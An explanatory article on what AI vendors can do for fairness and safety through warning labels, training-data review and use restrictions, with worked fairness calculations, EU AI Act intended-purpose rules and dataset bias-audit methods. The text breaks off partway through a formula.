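# Warning Labels, Training-Data Review and Use Restrictions: What AI Vendors Can Do for Fairness and Safety

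## The vendor's three measures and the problems they address

The vendor of an AI system can use warning labels, training-data review and use restrictions to reduce unfair or harmful results once other people start to use the system. The vendor is the organisation that develops or supplies the system; EU law calls it the provider. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer, a hospital or a police force. Warning labels tell deployers what the system does badly, training-data review lets the vendor correct the data the system learns from, and use restrictions limit what deployers do with it. Much of the difficulty with all three measures arises because the vendor is not present when a deployer makes a decision about somebody.

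### Who knows and controls what

Suppose, for example, that an employer wants software to read résumés and choose whom to interview. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which regulates such tools, gives this example in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer asks the vendor for a bias audit, which checks whether the tool favours some groups of applicants, and the vendor gives an independent auditor the selection records it has collected from several employers. The recruiter who reads the tool's output is the user. The applicant, who may not know that software is involved, is the person affected.

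Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research on AI hiring and the laws of New York City, Colorado and the EU to find out what each party controls. Their account of the four parties comes to roughly this:

| Party | Controls | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The algorithm's design and any customisation | How the tool performs at a particular employer |
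| Deployer (employer) | Choice of vendor, settings, cut-off scores | Training data and the algorithm's inner workings |
| User (recruiter) | Whether to follow or override a recommendation | How the tool weighs each factor |
| Person affected (applicant) | Whether to complain, contest or opt out | Scoring methods and filters |

The party legally responsible for a biased result therefore often cannot correct it. US employment law holds the employer liable, even though the employer cannot change the vendor's model. The vendor can, but it has no control over the cut-off score that the employer chose. New York's law puts more of the burden on the employer than most laws do. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that it places every duty on the employer and lets the vendor refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

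*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives confidentiality as one reason why knowledge of risks stays with suppliers. A supplier may also not know that it has created a risk, in which case it cannot warn anyone. "The vendor" may also be several companies. For example, one firm's software may extract facts from the résumé and another's may rank the candidates. Each may look unbiased when an auditor tests it alone, even if the combination discriminates. With language models, each organisation in the chain can also give the model standing instructions (a "system prompt") that change its behaviour, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each can see only the instructions it wrote itself.

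### Which failure each measure targets

Warning labels help customers who do not know a system's limits. A warning label is any statement by the vendor of a system's limits, risks or unsuitable uses, whether in the documentation or on the screen. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of software that detects smiles in photographs. The sample documentation cautions against using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training pictures recorded the shape of the mouth, not what the person felt. Customers could not work this out from the product's name, but a one-sentence warning is enough to inform them if they read it.

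A model trained on past decisions will learn whatever was wrong with them, and a warning label does not remove those faults. Dataset review means inspecting the training data for gaps, skewed labels, harmful content and proxies (fields that reveal a protected trait, as a postcode can reveal ethnicity). *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites Amazon, which abandoned an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

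Use restrictions are meant for cases where a sound system is used in the wrong setting. A résumé screener trained on one company's applicants can produce biased results at another company with a different applicant pool, even if the software is unchanged. The vendor can prohibit certain uses by contract or make them difficult through technical limits. Both require the vendor to define an intended use, meaning the task, users, population and conditions for which it offers the system. EU law has its own term, "intended purpose". Uses that the vendor advises against, forbids or has not tested are out of scope.

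More than one measure can address the same fault, so a vendor may have to choose between them. If the screener does badly on résumés from career-changers, the vendor could warn customers, add career-changers' résumés to the training data, or forbid customers to use the tool for jobs that attract career-changers. Correcting the data costs more than writing a warning, which is one reason to be suspicious of a vendor that only issues warnings.

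### Two measurements of fairness

Whether any of this makes a system fairer depends on what one measures. The selection-rate ratio compares how often people in different groups receive the favourable decision:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

selection-rate ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ another group's selection rate

This is the impact ratio in New York's rule, which always divides by the selection rate of the most selected group. In the DCWP example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. It selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For tools that produce a score instead of a yes or no, the share of each group that scores above the median replaces the selection rate.

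The best-known threshold for this ratio is the American four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. Under the text that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), applies, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the same text, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

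The second exception matters in the DCWP table of combined sex and ethnicity groups, where the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. This is just short of four-fifths, but the group had only 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected seven. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues against comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold because doing so raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. It proposes statistical tests that account for group size. New York's rule has a cruder remedy. It lets the auditor exclude from the ratio calculations any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, with a justification.

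The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC plans to rescind their interpretive parts, and the National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The ratio can still be used as a measurement whatever happens to the threshold. New York's rule, for example, requires auditors to calculate it but sets no pass mark.

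The other measurement is the error-rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often the system is wrong:

error rate = wrong decisions ÷ decisions of that kind

error-rate gap = one group's error rate − another group's error rate

Suppose that 50 applicants in group A can do the job and the tool rejects 10 of them, an error rate of 20%. In group B, 20 applicants can do the job and the tool rejects 8, or 40%. The gap in these errors, called false negatives, is 20 percentage points. A vendor can also calculate the gap in false positives, the unqualified applicants whom the tool lets through, and it matters which gap the vendor reports. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the operator of a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while those under surveillance care about the people it wrongly flags. Gebru and colleagues describe a very large gap in a test of three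 commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

A vendor usually cannot satisfy both measurements at once. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified, and the vendor has closed the error-rate gap completely, so that the tool advances 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. It selects 40 + 5 = 45 people from group A and 16 + 8 = 24 from group B, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.53, far below four-fifths. To select 45 people from group B as well, the tool would have to advance at least 25 of its 80 unqualified applicants, an error rate of 31% compared with 10% in group A.

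In general, let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the tool advances, and *f* the share of unqualified people it advances. The group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for groups A and B, their selection rates differ by (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*). The difference is zero only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool is no better than random selection.

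All of this assumes that the label "qualified" is accurate. In practice the label comes from records, such as managers' ratings of earlier hires, and the managers may have been unfair. Systematic error in the recorded outcomes a model learns from is called label bias. Where it is present, an error-rate gap of zero may mean only that the tool reproduces the old ratings equally well for every group. The choice between the two measurements therefore depends partly on how far one trusts the records, and a vendor should at least disclose which it chose. Without that disclosure, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, the suppliers of different components each pursue a different definition of fairness and can each claim to comply, while the assembled system meets no coherent standard.

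Safety here means avoiding harm from errors and from misuse. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of both in their sample documentation for a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The documentation advises against fully automated moderation, where nobody would catch a mistaken score, and against using the program to judge specific individuals, which somebody might do deliberately. A warning can help a careful moderator guard against errors, but the vendor needs a restriction for people who intend to misuse the program, because a warning does little to stop them.

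### Where the documents came from

In a first draft circulated in March 2018, Gebru and colleagues noted that every electronic component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had no standard equivalent, so Gebru and colleagues proposed one. It consists of questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: the reasons for making it, its contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

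The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the practical questions. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. Microsoft, Google and IBM soon began internal pilots.

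The model card followed within a year. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019 as a companion to the datasheet. It is a one- or two-page document, published with a trained model, that describes the model's intended use, test results and limitations. The team wanted the results broken down by group, and pointed to older industries that had been slow to do this. For example, carmakers began using crash-test dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

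The card also has a section for out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. Their examples are similarly blunt, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). The comparison is somewhat generous to model cards, because a toy label is printed on the box, where the person giving the toy to a child can see it, whereas a model card goes to a developer or a purchasing department, who may be several steps away from the recruiter or the applicant. A card also doesn't bind anyone. Its makers choose how much to fill in, and Mitchell and colleagues conceded that its accuracy depends on the makers' integrity.

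### What each measure depends on

A warning works only if someone writes it and the right person notices, understands and acts on it. As an illustration, if each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, the warning would work in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The hiring example has an obvious weak point at every step. Employers often receive a high-level summary instead of detailed documentation, recruiters may never see even that, and those who do may not know what a false negative rate is. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how people read and use model cards to future research.

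Someone must find and correct a fault in the training data, and the correction must then change how the model behaves. Finding the fault is hard because a reviewer who wants to know whether a dataset treats groups differently generally needs to know who belongs to which group. Gebru and colleagues warn that dataset makers often lack this information, sometimes for good privacy reasons. Even a careful correction may not change the model's behaviour. If a vendor deletes the gender column from its hiring records, the model may still infer gender from the proxies that remain. Only a new test of the model can show whether the correction worked. The first version of the toxicity program performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its developers then worked on the bias, and when Mitchell and colleagues tested the fifth version, its performance was much more even.

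A restriction needs a clear statement of what the vendor forbids, a way to detect breaches, and a means of enforcement. Stating the restriction is easier than detecting breaches, which depends on who holds the records of use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) explains that the company that built the model often doesn't hold them. The records go to whoever runs the application, and business customers expect their suppliers not to look at them. If the vendor has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the vendor may never learn of a breach, even though it had the right to stop it.

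## Stating what a system is for and what it is not for

A vendor has to write down what its system is for before it can review training data, write warnings or restrict use, because all three depend on a stated use. If a hiring dataset contains almost no applicants over 60, a reviewer cannot tell whether that matters without knowing which jobs the tool will be used for. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue more generally in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a defined goal, including whom the system is meant to serve. A warning about poor results also has to name the use in which they are poor.

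### Writing the statement

A usable statement takes about seven steps:

1. Name the task and the decision that depends on it. "Ranks applications so that a recruiter can decide which to read first" is a task, while "supports hiring" could mean almost anything.
2. Name the users and the training they need.
3. Describe the people affected, by country, language, age or whatever else could change the results.
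4. List the operating conditions, such as file formats, volumes and connected software.
5. Specify the human checks: who looks at the output, at what point, and with what power to overrule it.
6. List the misuses that the vendor can foresee, and what it will do about each.
7. Record which of these conditions the vendor has tested, on what data and with what result.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes most of these steps in its checklists, which draw on more than 100 publications and a session with 18 ethics specialists. The playbook collects expert advice and does not measure whether vendors that follow it cause less harm. It adds a check that the intended use matches the terms on which the vendor obtained its data. If a university released a set of résumés for research only, a vendor should not build a commercial screener on it.

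The sixth step is probably the hardest, because foreseeable misuse includes well-meant uses. Smith and colleagues discuss researchers who built a model to predict prison terms as a scientific exercise, with no plan to deploy it. A court might still adopt such a model to support its sentencing. A vendor can get a more realistic list of foreseeable misuses by asking its sales and support staff what customers have already tried to do.

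In the seventh step, vendors also need to distinguish uses they haven't tested from uses the tool is unsuitable for. If a vendor has never tried its tool on scanned résumés, for example, a buyer can run its own test. But if the tool failed on them, the vendor should tell the buyer, who can then skip the test.

### What EU law attaches to the statement

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its vendor states. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, if it is itself such a product, or if its intended purpose falls within the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes employment.

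Article 3 of the Act (European Commission online edition) defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its sales material, instructions and technical documentation. If the manual limits a tool to ranking applications but the brochure promises automatic rejection, the vendor cannot rely on the manual alone. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A recruiter short of time who reads only the top 20 applications would be an example.

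Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must include the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider measured in testing, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the risks from foreseeable misuse and the human oversight measures. The provider must give results for specific groups only "when appropriate", which leaves room for argument about the figures that matter most for fairness.

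Article 26 requires a deployer to take measures to ensure it follows the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and, where it controls the input data, check that the data suit the intended purpose. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. A vague statement weakens all these duties, since an instruction to "use responsibly" is hard to break.

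Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last can happen by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* imagines that Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its general assistant, and that an employee of one customer does it anyway. That customer would have changed Copilot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may not notice that this has happened.

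The law is less clear for a tool that is already high-risk. An employer might, for example, use an unaltered CV screener to choose staff for promotion. The Act's definition of substantial modification covers changes to a system that alter its assessed purpose, but it is debatable whether using the same software differently counts as changing the system. Either way, the employer would be departing from the instructions.

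### The timetable in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 13, 25 and 26 applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter here are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions, including intended purpose |
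| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The omnibus applies this exemption by type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of a CV screener before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. This gives vendors a reason to release early and then avoid significant design changes, even if the design turns out to be biased.

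### How medical devices differ

Regulators of medical devices have relied on the maker's stated use for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for the use its maker states, and the maker generally may not promote it for other uses. Doctors may still use a lawfully sold device for other conditions ("off-label" use), because federal law does not let the FDA regulate the practice of medicine.

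A maker can exploit the gap between a product's stated use and its actual use. In the case that led to the US Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, a company twice failed to get a bone-screw system cleared for spinal surgery. It then split the system into parts, applied again for use in the long bones of the arms and legs, and succeeded. Surgeons then used the screws in spines. Patients alleged that the stated use was deceptive, but the Court held that federal law barred their claims of fraud on the FDA.

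The case for letting doctors depart from the stated use is that they are licensed, examine the patient and answer for malpractice. This argument is weaker for recruiters, who usually have no licence and may never meet the applicant. Under the AI Act, deployers are therefore expected to follow the instructions.

The two approaches will overlap from August 2028, when the high-risk duties start to apply to AI in medical devices. Article 26 contains no exception for a doctor's judgement. The omnibus allows the Commission to relax many of the Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection, but not those in Article 26. A hospital that tolerates off-label use of an AI device may therefore have to justify doing so.

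### Narrow and broad statements

The main argument for a narrow statement of purpose is that someone can test the system against it. Suppose a vendor wants 500 test cases for every combination of conditions. A job-application screener that covers two kinds of job, one language and two file formats has four combinations and needs 2,000 cases. A general assistant with 100 tasks, 20 languages and five types of user has 10,000 combinations and needs five million cases, and its customers will soon think of tasks that aren't among the 100.

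A broad statement may still be accurate for a general-purpose model. Customers buy these models partly for uses that nobody has listed, most of them harmless, so a vendor that said its model was only for summarising letters would be misdescribing it. The deployer also knows its setting better than the vendor does. On this view, the vendor should test general abilities and known dangers, and whoever builds a hiring tool on the model should write the narrow statement for that tool.

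*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents under the Act can be harder to discern. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) address this. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. This gives vendors of such systems a strong incentive to list excluded uses.

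Critics can reasonably object that a list of excluded uses moves liability without changing the product. Under the amended Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer who turns a vendor's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the vendor must normally give that customer documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms may therefore leave a customer with all the provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them.

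A vendor cannot prepare evidence for every dangerous use a customer might choose, and it seems fair that whoever ignores a clear prohibition bears the consequences. This defence of the vendor is convincing if it means the prohibition, but much weaker if it also advertises to personnel departments or knows that many customers screen applicants with its product. The word "consistently" in SRD's summary is useful because an auditor can compare the exclusion with the vendor's brochures, sales presentations and product design.

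EU law no longer lets vendors rely on a system's stated purpose when the harm is sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the omnibus has banned the sale of systems intended to make such images. The ban also covers systems with another purpose if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the vendor lacks adequate safeguards. There is no equivalent ban for biased hiring, where the stated purpose still matters a great deal.

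Even a narrow statement has limits when the system is an agent, meaning AI that takes a series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system's boundaries are clear when it goes into use. The paper describes Anthropic's 2025 trials of its model Claude running an office vending machine, a task that can be stated in one sentence. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The task was the same but the people dealing with the agent were different, so a statement for an agent needs to cover who can give it instructions and what it may spend.

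A vendor of a general model can combine the two approaches by publishing a list of uses it has tested, a list of uses it forbids, and a statement that all other uses are untested. For decisions about people's jobs, credit or health, a buyer should probably either insist that its use be on the tested list or pay for its own test.

### A worked example

The following tool and all its figures are invented. A vendor sells software that screens CVs, and its website states: "Our AI helps employers find the best talent faster. Customers should use it responsibly and keep a human in the loop." No test result could contradict this. A testable version might read:

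| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Ranks applications for warehouse and customer-service jobs so that recruiters can decide which to read first |
| Users | Recruiters who have completed the vendor's training |
| People affected | Adults applying for these jobs in Ireland |
| Conditions | CVs in English, as text files of up to four pages |
| Human check | A recruiter reads every application before the employer rejects it |
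| Foreseeable misuses | Rejecting low-ranked applicants unread; ranking staff for promotion or redundancy |
| Tested on | 600 women and 600 men whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified |
| Not tested on | Scanned CVs; career breaks of more than two years |
| Claim | The shares of qualified women and qualified men ranked in the bottom half differ by at most 5 percentage points |

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft guidelines do not accept a human in the loop as enough to take the tool out of the high-risk class. The human check may also not happen, since reading 400 applications at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours, and an employer may have bought the tool to avoid that work. The vendor should ask its customers whether they read the applications and, if they don't, test the tool as one that rejects people.

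An auditor can now check the claim. Suppose that the tool puts 114 of the 600 women (19%) and 102 of the 600 men (17%) in the bottom half. The gap is 2 points, which looks comfortable. For shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> in groups of size *n*, however, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) ÷ *n*]

or 4.3 points here. The true gap could be as large as 6.3 points, so the vendor has not yet shown that it is at most 5. If the percentages stayed the same, it would need about 1,260 qualified applicants in each group to do so. Until it has them, it should change the 5 in its claim to a 7.

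## Reviewing a training dataset for bias

Once a vendor has stated what its system is for, it can check whether the training data suit that use. The check has six steps: tracing where the data came from, comparing the groups in the data with those among the people the system will be used on, examining the labels, testing for proxies, searching for harmful or unlawful content, and recording the findings. Suppose the vendor of the CV screener for Irish warehouse and customer-service jobs trained it on 10,000 old applications, each marked "hired" or "rejected". This vendor's figures are again fictitious.

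### Tracing the data

For each source, the reviewer needs to know who collected the records, when and why, what licence or consent covers them, and which people could not have been included. An agency's archive of shortlisted candidates, for example, omits everyone the agency turned away. The reviewer can measure progress by the share of records traced to a known source.

In the example, 6,000 records come from warehouse companies, where 20% of the applicants were women, and 4,000 come from call centres, where 45% were. That makes 1,200 + 1,800 = 3,000 women, or 30% of all applicants. The vendor can see from this breakdown that more call-centre records would raise the overall percentage of women but add no data on women who apply to warehouses.

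Tracing is often harder than this because dataset makers document so little. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices against 143 indicators, grouped into several categories. They gave a dataset credit for a whole category if its documentation covered a single indicator. Even with this generous scoring, the documentation largely omitted consent and privacy for datasets scraped from the web or derived from older ones. Scraped datasets also dominated among those with more than 1,000 hours of recordings, so a vendor that needs a lot of data will often have to accept a poor record of its origin.

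### Comparing group shares

representation ratio = a group's share of the data ÷ its share of the population of use

The population of use is the people to whom customers will apply the system. In the example, women make up 30% of the data and 45% of the job applicants, so their ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67. A vendor that compared its data with the general population, which is about half women, would get 0.60 and aim for the wrong share of women. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) describes a "diversity loss" that vendors can report when there are several groups. It is 1 minus the lowest ratio, or 0.33 here. The number of examples also matters, because a group that makes up 1% of the data has 100,000 examples in a dataset of ten million records but only 100 in a dataset of 10,000.

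Many datasets don't record which group each person belongs to. The vendor can guess, for example from first names, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and make them look more alike. Suppose that employers hired 8% of the women and 12% of the men in the example, and that software mislabels the sex of 20% of each group, regardless of who was hired. The group labeled female then contains 2,400 women and 1,400 men, with a hiring rate of 9.5%. The group labeled male contains 5,600 men and 600 women, with a rate of 11.6%. The ratio of the two rates appears to be 0.82, which is above the four-fifths threshold, when it is really 0.67.

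Asking people is more accurate, but the resulting file could do harm if it leaked or a recruiter saw it. EU data protection law gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act allows vendors of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The vendor must also limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. Vendors could sensibly have a separate team hold the answers under code numbers and give the developers only totals. Some people will still decline to answer, and they may be the ones with the most reason to fear discrimination.

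Photographs of faces rarely come with a record of age, sex or skin type. Lafargue and colleagues developed an audit for them that needs between 100 and 1,000 hand-made annotations:

1. Annotators classify a sample of faces by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology.
2. A neural network learns from their work and classifies the rest. Existing software estimates age and sex.
3. The auditor measures the accuracy *A* of the automatic labels and replaces a random share, 1 − *A*, with labels drawn from the target population. If the labels are 90% accurate, the auditor replaces 10%.
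4. Three statistical tests compare the result with the target. The auditor repeats the replacement and the tests several times, takes the median result of each test, and reports a mismatch if at least two of the three tests find one.

The third step guards against mistaking the network's errors for bias, a real risk because the network correctly classified the skin type of only 76% of faces in one dataset and at most 65% in another. A variant of the audit compares men with women within the dataset.

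One of the two datasets contained 10,000 computer-generated faces that the supplier had balanced by ethnicity. The women were still 1.37 times as likely as the men to have the lightest skin type, and the men were 1.41 times as likely as the women to have the darkest. A reviewer who checked only the ethnic totals would have missed these differences. The other dataset was a sample of 1,500 faces from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. In that sample, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

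The audit is deliberately lenient because Lafargue and colleagues would rather miss some real differences than put people off with false alarms. It accepted 20 of 135 comparisons with a target population as matching, whereas the same tests without the correction accepted six. A vendor should therefore take a failed test seriously but not advertise a passed one as proof of balance.

### Examining the labels

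label ratio = one group's rate of favourable labels ÷ another group's rate

In the example, employers hired 240 of 3,000 women (8%) and 840 of 7,000 men (12%), which gives a label ratio of 0.67. It is a coincidence that the representation ratio has the same value. Suppose the vendor corrects the headcount by replacing 1,500 men's records with women's records from the same employers:

| | Before | After |
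|---|---|---|
| Women's records | 3,000 (30%) | 4,500 (45%) |
| Women marked "hired" | 240 (8%) | 360 (8%) |
| Men's records | 7,000 (70%) | 5,500 (55%) |
| Men marked "hired" | 840 (12%) | 660 (12%) |
| Representation ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Label ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The new records come from the same hiring decisions, so the number of women who applied and the number hired both grow by half, and the hiring rate for women stays at 8%. The model would still learn that employers prefer men.

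A low label ratio does not prove that the labels are unfair. The reviewer should first rule out chance, which is easy here because the gap of 4 percentage points is more than six times its standard error. Another possibility is that women applied more often to employers who hired few people of either sex. Suppose the vendor checks this and finds rates of 8% for women and 12% for men at both the warehouses and the call centres. The remaining question is whether the men were better candidates, and someone has to reread applications to answer it.

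The vendor could choose the CVs of 500 rejected women and 500 rejected men at random, remove names and other signs of sex, and give them to experienced recruiters. Suppose the recruiters would have hired 30 of the women (6%) and 10 of the men (2%). Applied to the 2,760 rejected women and 6,160 rejected men, those rates add about 166 women and 123 men to those employers hired. The corrected hiring rates are 406 ÷ 3,000 = 13.5% for women and 963 ÷ 7,000 = 13.8% for men, a ratio of 0.98. Nearly all of the gap would then come from the old decisions. The estimate is rough because the true rate among rejected women could easily be 4% or 8%, and the recruiters may share some of the original managers' prejudices.

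Sometimes every label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe the classic case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems used the algorithm to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but the vendor had trained it to predict medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

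Counting the patients of each race in the dataset could not have revealed this fault, and adding more Black patients' records would not have fixed it, because the new records would have understated illness in the same way. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the vendor on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had had more chronic illness than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%.

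Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of missing records and wrong labels in a controlled experiment. In the training data of seven datasets, they either removed records of a disadvantaged group or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged. The table shows the resulting gap between the two groups, in percentage points, in the share of truly positive cases that the model recognised.

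| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes in the US census, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| German credit records, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Employment in a US survey, ethnic minorities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as removing all women from the data. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it, although most of those differences were within the experiment's margin of noise.

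Headcounts still matter. Most of these datasets are tables, where a model can apply much of what it learns about one group to another. It may be less able to do this with faces or accents. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results to excuse a lack of diversity. When good records from a small group are scarce, they recommend saving those records for testing the model. They also recommend comparing several possible target labels before choosing one, which might have exposed the problem with medical costs.

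### Testing for proxies

Wrong labels did little harm in the employment survey. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to weak proxies, meaning that the other fields revealed little about a person's ethnicity, so the model had difficulty treating the groups differently. They test for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the other fields, then measuring its AUC (area under the curve). For sex, this is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly. The employment survey scored 0.68 for ethnicity, while the income data scored 0.93 for sex and the chest X-rays 0.998.

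If the CV screener's data scored 0.90, the vendor would remove one field at a time to see which fields the score depended on. Sports clubs and career breaks are obvious candidates. Deleting a strong proxy can help, but it may also remove information an employer legitimately wants.

Ceccon and colleagues combine this score with two others in what they call a data bias profile. Underrepresentation is the historically advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's. In the example this is men's share minus women's, 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and it would be negative if women outnumbered men. The vendor should compare this with the gap among actual applicants, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. For label bias, the reviewer trains a model on the recorded labels and calculates the "separation difference":

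SD = ½ [(AUC<sub>men</sub> − AUC<sub>women</sub>) + (xAUC<sub>men,women</sub> − xAUC<sub>women,men</sub>)]

AUC<sub>men</sub> is the probability that the model ranks a hired man above a rejected man, and xAUC<sub>men,women</sub> is the probability that it ranks a hired man above a rejected woman. If employers rejected many qualified women, the hired and rejected women will look alike and the model will not separate them well. Suppose the four values, in the order of the formula, are 0.80, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.66. The separation difference is ½ (0.10 + 0.18) = 0.14.

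When Ceccon and colleagues added one fault at a time to the data, the matching score generally rose while the other two stayed fairly flat. However, the label score barely moved on a dataset of criminal defendants. The researchers set no threshold for too much bias, and they concede that the scores may not distinguish biased data from real differences between groups. The label score probably also misses consistent prejudice. If employers had rejected every woman with a career break, a model could learn that rule and easily separate the rejected women from the others. The profile takes little effort to produce and helps reviewers decide where to look, but it doesn't replace rereading the CVs.

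A model can also pick up features that have nothing to do with a person, such as the camera that took a photograph. The G-AUDIT framework, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, tests any attribute in the records. An attribute is a risk if it helps to predict the label and the model can also detect it in the input:

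utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

detectability = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *Â*)

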